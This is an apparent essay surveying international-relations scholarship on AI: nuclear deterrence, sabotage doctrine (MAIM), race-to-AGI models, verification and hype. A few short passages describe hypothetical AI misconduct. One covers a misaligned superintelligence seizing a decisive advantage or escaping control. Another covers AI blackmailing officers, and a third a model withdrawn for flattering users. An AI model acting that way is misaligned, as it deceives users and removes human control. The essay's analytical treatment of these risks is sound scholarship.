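Fearon begins with Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's safety depended on its armed forces, its economy and its allies. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a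 crisis if it cares more about the outcome. Even explosive economic growth would therefore not let a country seize a nuclear rival's territory.

AI could change this only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same time. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, its chance of sinking all ten would be only about 60%, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. A real attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the actual enemy. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds.

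He also relies on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys. But results of this kind often concern the hardest versions of a problem, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation. The impossibility of a full test is a stronger objection, because it would remain however good the computer was.

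Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. If those had been nuclear missiles, the same success rate would have let three through. Better defences would also push a rival to deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

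**How AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and what Fearon thinks a defender could do**

| What AI might do | What the defender could do |
|---|---|
| Find submarines and mobile launchers | Add decoys, move submarines into large inland lakes, or hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits |
| Break into the systems that control nuclear weapons | Cut those systems off from outside networks and send orders in code, using printed tables of random numbers |
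| Shoot down incoming missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance |
| Brainwash or blackmail officers and leaders | Fearon has no answer |

Fearon admits that he does not know what anyone could do about the last of these, though he regards near-universal mind control as fanciful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Winning an argument falls far short of controlling a general, but Fearon's case is weakest on this route, and AI has plainly advanced along it.

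The countermeasures have their own dangers. Smuggled bombs could fall into the wrong hands, and a missile built to accept no signals after launch cannot be recalled. Fearon accepts that states might have a costly and risky arms race before they restored secure deterrence. He thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, because few leaders would find one worth the risk. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

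His argument also covers fewer countries than it may seem to. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of their arsenals might not survive a surprise attack. The leader in AI could still dominate states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. That would fall short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes, but it would greatly change world politics. Such dominance might also lead many of those states to build nuclear weapons.

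Fearon expects AI to matter in conventional war, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. Hacking might even discourage war a little if both sides were good at it, since no commander could be sure that a complicated operation would work.

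He worries more about weapons of mass destruction reaching individuals and small groups. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly virus, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Governments have reasons to hold back, including fear of retaliation and of infecting their own citizens, but a terrorist may not. He also expects AI to help small groups spread propaganda that destroys trust, which would make it harder for societies to deal with these dangers. The United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from others, as Washington and Moscow did in preventing nuclear proliferation. But they would find an agreement very hard to check, because a laboratory that makes a virus can look much like one that makes a vaccine.

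### Invention and adoption

Horowitz's comparison of AI with electricity raises a different doubt, about whether the inventor of a technology gains the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied general-purpose technologies, which have uses across many industries, and concluded that countries rise by adopting them widely rather than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more in the long run because its firms and engineers used new machine tools across the economy. By the same logic, a country with a slightly worse AI model could overtake the inventor if more of its companies and officials learned to use the model.

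Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who cite Ding in their chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone too close together for any of them to remake the international order. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models have competed with Western ones despite US export controls. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed a chapter, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and then put it to better use. Theft would shorten a lead further. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that China could easily steal the key algorithms unless American labs greatly improved their security.

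Armed forces also have to integrate new military technology. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classifies AGI as an information technology, like the internet or radio, which has military effects only when connected to weapons or infrastructure. Adversaries then respond. In Ukraine, for example, both armies now guide drones by fibre-optic cable to avoid radio jamming. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and that an army has to settle thousands of small questions before it can use the drones. People and organisations disagree about the answers, and more intelligence does not remove their conflicts of interest.

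The usual reply is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings. An AI agent can start with the software a company already has and then help replace it. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps improving without an agreed slowdown. In the 2023 survey by Grace and her co-authors, more than half of the researchers saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

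How much this matters depends on the kind of weapon. A leader with six months to act could use new hacking tools at once, but it would struggle to build and test a national missile shield in that time, even with robot workers. The case for a decisive advantage is therefore strongest for attacks that need little new hardware. But Fearon notes that a cyberattack on nuclear forces would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would have to follow up by bombing the target or overthrowing its government.

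### What superiority can buy

Even a state with unmatched weapons may not get its way. Most wars are limited: governments commit only part of their resources and stop when their losses outweigh what they hope to gain. The United States was far ahead of the Taliban in every military technology and spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. American leaders could have used far more force, but few voters thought the country's survival was at stake.

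A nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dominate either. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb the next year. American leaders were unwilling to start a nuclear war, and they had few bombs at first.

AI could weaken these precedents by making force easier to use. Voters tire of an occupation partly because their soldiers die in it, and a state with robot soldiers and near-perfect surveillance might be able to occupy a country indefinitely. Aschenbrenner describes such methods when he writes about dictators, but a democracy could use them abroad. A very large lead might remove the old limits of money and political will, though a small one would not.

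Dominance can also provoke resistance. Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism", but many realists in IR would expect other states to arm or ally against a country that seemed about to dominate them. American allies might hesitate too, because they would have to trust every future president with the same power. But states do not always resist. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States was so far ahead that no other country could realistically challenge it. If he was right, resistance should be strongest while rivals still think they can catch up, and Aschenbrenner's strategy has to pass through that stage.

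### War over an advantage that may not exist

Fearon's argument reassures only people who believe it. Mueller, in the same volume, points out that governments act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. He worries most about preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before it is too late. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models or the people who build them.

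Leaders who fear a rival will start a war only if they also decide that attacking would serve them better than waiting. Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging an attack into three groups. A state can protect its AI industry with stronger defences and spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. It can threaten to retaliate, although such threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Or it can make peace more attractive by sharing technology or being open about its plans. Mueller recalls Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because they thought their position would only get worse, and suggests that Chinese leaders might feel the same if they expected to lose the race to AGI.

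These methods can work against each other. A country that protects its data centres is harder to attack, but its rivals may feel less secure because they can no longer stop it. Sharing technology with rivals may reduce their suspicion but also increase their power. Mueller therefore favours measures with few such drawbacks, such as better ways to trace cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could follow this advice, because companies seeking investment have an incentive to oversell AGI and get more attention than the government does.

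Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, extend the argument for protection by proposing that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as nuclear powers did with their missiles during the Cold War. A rival would then gain less from attacking, and the United States could continue its research.

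### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that sole control of superintelligence could be decisive, and conclude that no great power would let a rival get it. Each power would threaten to sabotage its rival's project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

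Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would disable a dangerous project before the project succeeded. It would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. This could give one state an overwhelming lead and could also leave humans with no control over the resulting systems. To reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, governments would tell each other which activities would provoke them and gradually introduce inspections.

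Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder for governments to observe, and therefore to deter, than MAIM's designers admit. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspecting data centres, which could eventually add to what spies find out. A satellite image of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more capable AI system.

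The threshold for sabotage is another problem. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that AI systems might go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested the threat. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a state might cross the line into automated research without its rival knowing.

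The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, that it would lose an investment of 5 if sabotage succeeded, and that it gets nothing if it stops. On average, it gains by continuing unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time. If successful sabotage also led to a war in which the government lost another 100, continuing would stop being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage reached about 49%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that most of the deterrence would come from fear of a wider war, and that fear also makes the arrangement dangerous.

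Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help without stopping every project. The threat would push a determined rival to spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, and a rival that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. But a rival might protect its data centres for innocent reasons. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants heavy security to keep out thieves and terrorists.

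Better protection of AI projects could make MAIM less stable over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but note that American leaders risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead to justify such risks, since the Chinese and American programmes were probably only months apart.

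Hendrycks and Khoja also blame the risk of escalation on the race itself, because frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that they invented the danger, but it does not show that governments should adopt sabotage, since rivals who expect it may hide their work or strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. His approach requires more trust than the two governments now have, but a mistake in carrying it out would be less likely to start a war.

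### Who would hold the advantage

Most of this debate is about what Washington or Beijing could do with a lead. Bostrom also asked whether the AI system itself might take the advantage, and thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of humans to use one to form a singleton. Fearon's argument is less reassuring in this case, because nuclear weapons deter a government by threatening its cities. A misaligned system might not care about any city, though it would probably need power stations and data centres. It could also destroy civilisation without a decisive advantage, in an attack that destroyed the system too.

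AI safety writers who expect a decisive advantage tend to treat its size as a purely technical matter. If Mueller is right, their forecasts also affect how governments behave, and a mistaken forecast could start a war just as a correct one could. The writers can reduce that risk without hiding what they believe by saying which capability they expect, how soon it could work and what a defender could do before then. A government told only that its rival will have "complete dominance" has little to consider except racing or attacking, but if it hears that AI may soon be able to track submarines, its navy can start building decoys.

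## Whether states are racing, and what race models assume

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has to decide how fast to move. Most writers call the resulting contest an "AI race", but they use the phrase to mean three different things.

In an arms race, two states keep adding to their weapons because they fear each other or want incompatible things. The race has no finish line, and either state can slow down safely if the other does too. A race to invent something first ends when one side succeeds. In a patent race, for example, the winner gets exclusive rights and the runner-up may get nothing, so both have a reason to rush. Long-term economic competition has no set end and no single winner. Japan and the United States competed in car-making for decades, and both grew richer. A country that skips safety tests to release an AI model a month earlier gains little in economic competition,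 but that month could decide a race to invent something first.

Many authors shift between different meanings of "race". *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an "arms race" between teams trying to invent the first AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps opens her chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues with an "AI arms race", illustrates it with a warning about the gap between rich and poor, and then discusses how fast to reach AGI. The volume's editors note that their contributors share no definition of a race, and they cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Lawfare, declares "a race to achieve global dominance" but then describes the benefits of having the largest AI ecosystem, an economic aim. As a columnist for the Lowy Institute points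 out, the metaphor suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, whether or not they exist.

### Teams that cut corners

Armstrong and colleagues developed the standard model of a race to invent first. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

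A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and a *µ* of 1.5, and neither knows either team's capability. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of success and there is no risk of disaster. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it will win about 56% of the time and nine-tenths of those wins will succeed, so its chance of success rises slightly to 51%. Its rival then has a reason to lower its safety too, and the process stops when both reach 0.75. From there, a team that dropped to 0.5 would win 65% of the time, but half of those wins would be disasters. At 0.75, each team has only a 37.5% chance of success and the risk of disaster is 25%, so both are worse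 off than when they started.

**Risk of disaster when *µ* is 1.5 (own calculations from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues)**

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and when there are many teams, the winner is rarely a weak one.

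Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and if everyone's capability is public, a leader with a small lead must cut its precautions to stay ahead. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, but add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

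Later work casts doubt on the advice on secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace. The two results probably differ because the teams in the older model choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas the firms in the newer one keep choosing and can hold back as long as they see their rival doing the same.

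The older model also limits how bad a disaster can be. At full enmity, a team considers coming second as bad as human extinction, so the model cannot represent a government that hates its rival but fears extinction more than losing.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) replaces the teams with two countries. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build it. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the danger of a rushed AGI.

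The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating alone, is larger than *c*. In the table below, *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 12.

**Payoffs in the RAND model (invented figures)**

| Choices | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for it, 53 for the other | 62 for it, 38 for the other |
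| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

If the cost is 5, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not be credible. If the cost is 20, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, so mutual restraint is stable once both countries expect it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because 50 is better than 38.

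This last result depends on the danger being the same whether one country rushes or both do, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If a second rushed project added more than 12 to the shared cost, a country in this example would hold back even while its rival raced.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn returns from ordinary progress until it does. Suppose each country picks a pace and keeps to it, and the shared cost is 5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if it earns a country at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint must earn at least 7 more per round. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why the cautious country would earn more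 in the meantime, since a faster developer can usually sell better products.

The condition for cooperation is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. If AGI is far enough away, cooperation then requires only that both countries earn more when both hold back than when both race. This is plausible because racing is expensive. But the threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

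### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions of those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive.

First, a rival that believes all this will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack. A state could avoid this danger only if its rival did not grasp what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race, in which case the state's own victory is far from assured. Second, a machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast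 for anyone else to keep up, and theorists of AI risk expect control to be hardest under those conditions. Third, whoever controlled the machine would have the same power over their own country, and the public would have no say in a secret, hurried project.

They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. The RAND model has the same structure when the shared cost is high.

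Katzke and Futerman's argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes the assumptions they attack. It matters less to a government that wants AI for economic growth or modestly better weapons, and they say that a state can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also assume defensive realism, and a government that wanted dominance more than security might accept the risks of racing.

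In a trust dilemma, even a cautious government will race if it thinks its rival has already started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish state prefers a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes no risk. The other variables are the size of the frontrunner's lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from a catastrophe and a measure of technological uncertainty. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe can be much greater.

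Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

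Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as Katzke and Futerman argue. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, Subversion occurs when the cost of catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

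*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, gives some support to this picture of the laggard. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a short game do not have a cabinet, a budget or voters, so the result shows that falling behind can tempt people to develop unsafely, but it shows little about how strongly governments feel that temptation.

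The thresholds look easy to reach, since few leaders would deny that human extinction is at least nine times as bad as beating China or the United States is good. But they depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 1% risk and brought the same gain in speed, a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as a safe victory is good for a mutual pause to be stable. Two governments that consider extinction equally bad could therefore still disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently.

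The model also assumes that when both states pause under a moratorium, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely. That describes a slow, perfectly safe race better than it describes a ban, under which nobody might get superintelligence for decades. A government that expected great benefits from the technology would find a ban less attractive than the model implies.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, citing the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the summits that followed. But President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office, as Lawfare recounts. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their claim that a moratorium may be closer than people think therefore needs better evidence, though neither point affects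 the algebra in their model.

### Governments, companies and middle powers

Most of these models treat a country as one player with one set of preferences. IR scholars often do the same, but some have studied what this leaves out. In his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison explained decisions partly as the result of bargaining between officials and of the routines of large organisations. An AI policy could emerge the same way if a trade ministry wants exports, a defence ministry wants a military lead and a safety institute wants more time for tests. Roussel and colleagues note that a president who faces an election every four years may act against the country's long-term interest. A pause would be especially hard to defend to voters, who would notice the lost growth but could never see the disaster the pause had prevented.

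Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments set the pace of development, but private companies build the most capable systems. If several American companies compete with each other as well as with China, the race has more than two teams, which implies greater danger under Armstrong and colleagues' model. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce the danger only if it also bound the companies.

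Verification is a third difficulty. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would not be part of the ordinary economy. They seem to have in mind a state programme like the Manhattan Project. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, find that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's account fits better if a company develops superintelligence as the next version of a commercial product.

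Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more hopeful in his chapter of the same volume. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies make, and large data centres are hard to hide. But he accepts that a country can use a data centre abroad, that it is hard to check what chips are doing, and that better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same hardware.

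Two-player models also leave out everyone else. The policy writer Anton Leicht has written about "middle powers", countries that cannot build the most advanced AI and will depend on access to American or Chinese systems. Brundage points out that making the best chips requires ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, so some of their governments could slow the supposed race. Other countries could join it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most probably had too little computing power to matter, but as training becomes cheaper, a pause by two countries would address less of the danger.

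### Kreps and Brundage on speed

The models all assume that going faster means taking more risk. Kreps disputes this for relations between states. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the "pre-AGI zone", a long period in which governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that this uncertainty drives the security dilemma that Jervis described. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quick and fairly open move to AGI would shorten the dangerous period.

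Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure", a tool that could show leaders how a rival might read a blockade or how sanctions might lead to escalation. Governments and companies would run separate systems but test them against common standards. If both sides got similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do so. External testing of new models, which sometimes lasted months, now takes days or weeks. He accepts that better methods could explain some of the reduction, but companies still release models with faults they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. He fears the same habits will spread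 to military systems and make four kinds of crisis more likely: a "flash war" that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, a preemptive war, a catastrophic attack with AI-designed weapons, and loss of control.

They disagree partly about timing. In September 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to his forecast. This weakens her case for acceleration, since the uncertain period may be short even without extra effort.

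Her argument also depends on openness as much as speed, because she assumes that governments will be able to follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of computing facilities. A state that believes it is racing has good reason to hide both, a problem the volume's editors also raise. Governments might also distrust a rival's forecasts, because the rival could feed false information into a shared simulation as easily as it could lie to a diplomat.

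Brundage's evidence also has a gap. It comes from companies that cut corners to win customers, and he infers that states will do the same for military advantage. He concedes that procurement rules and a strong preference for human control may slow armed forces' adoption of AI. Still, he recommends common safety and security standards, ways to check compliance, and rewards for taking part, which would all reduce the uncertainty Kreps fears.

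### Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Leading American AI companies say they want to build AGI, but the evidence that governments are racing is weaker. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts the companies' pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. He studies AI risk at Cambridge, and is sceptical about the race without being indifferent to the technology's dangers. Abraham and colleagues likewise cite evidence that China may prioritise spreading AI through its economy over building the most advanced models.

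Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the story of a race with China to technology companies and investors, who promote it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. According to The Wire China, companies also use it to call for more energy infrastructure. These companies and investors have a financial interest in the story, but that does not make it false. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds stronger evidence against it in the aims of China's strategy.

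Some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion in investment. A published strategy also cannot rule out a secret state project. And a state can race without a real opponent. The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get there first, and it continued after learning in late 1944 that the German programme was far behind.

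In September 2026 the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but the Chinese text says only "AI". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses it as another name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not show that the governments are discussing machines far more capable than humans. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

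Late that September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In race-model terms, audits could reassure each company that its competitors are keeping their promises, although a voluntary promise is easy to drop when a competitor pulls ahead. Trump backed building more data centres at the same time, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

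None of this slows development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for more than twenty years. But the public evidence fits a race among companies, most of them American, within a long-term economic and military competition between their governments, rather than an all-out race to superintelligence between two states. In 2024, as Katzke and Futerman recount, a congressional commission recommended that the United States fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. If either government started one, the other would have much better reason to think it was in a race.

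### What each picture of a race leaves out

Kreps treats AGI as a tool for prediction. She discusses hallucinations, where a model produces false information, but not a system that works against its owners. Governments that reason as she does might keep a safety technique secret to preserve their lead, although sharing it would protect their own citizens if a rival lost control of its AGI.

Armstrong and colleagues make that common danger central to their model, but the teams in it can only choose a level of safety. They cannot make alliances, trade concessions, spy on each other or sign a treaty. The paper recommends building trust and merging projects but does not explain how hostile states would come to do either, a question IR scholars have studied since the first nuclear talks.

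In all the race models described here, the game ends when someone builds the first advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Much of the theory that IR scholars now apply to AI comes from studying the decades that followed.

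## What critics mean by AI hype

Every model of an AI race assumes that very capable systems are coming and will matter a great deal. Critics who doubt this usually speak of "hype", but they use the word for at least four different criticisms, and some could be right while others are wrong. For example, someone could believe that AI is improving as fast as its makers claim and still expect offices and armies to need decades to make good use of it.

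Some critics say people overstate what AI can do now. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. This criticism has reached international relations, where Bode cites a 2023 interview with Gebru titled "Don't Fall for the AI Hype".

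Other critics think people overstate future progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was "hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, expects machines to surpass humans eventually, but not through language models. According to The Decoder, a growing number of AI researchers see language models as a dead end and want new designs.

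Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's social effects to come slowly, however good the technology gets. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from an invention, and that this usually takes decades. Horowitz and Ding make a similar argument about military and economic power.

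Critics also question the motives behind warnings of catastrophe. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom work as advertising because they make the product sound immensely powerful.

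### Why IR scholars distrust talk of revolution

IR scholars have heard similar predictions before. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which hackers could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid. Nothing on that scale happened over the next decade. The political scientist Thomas Rid had already argued that cyberwar had never taken place and probably never would.

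In the forum edited by Baele and Bukhari, Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen use this history to criticise their own field's work on AI. Western experts prepared for attacks on computer networks, but few recognised the threat of online information warfare until after Russia's 2014–16 campaign against American politics. They could have foreseen it, because companies had been reshaping the web for commercial purposes since the 1990s. Early writers also assumed that hackers could stay anonymous, which would encourage attacks. Later research found that investigators can often identify an attacker given enough time and money, so a government considering an attack has to weigh the political consequences of getting caught.

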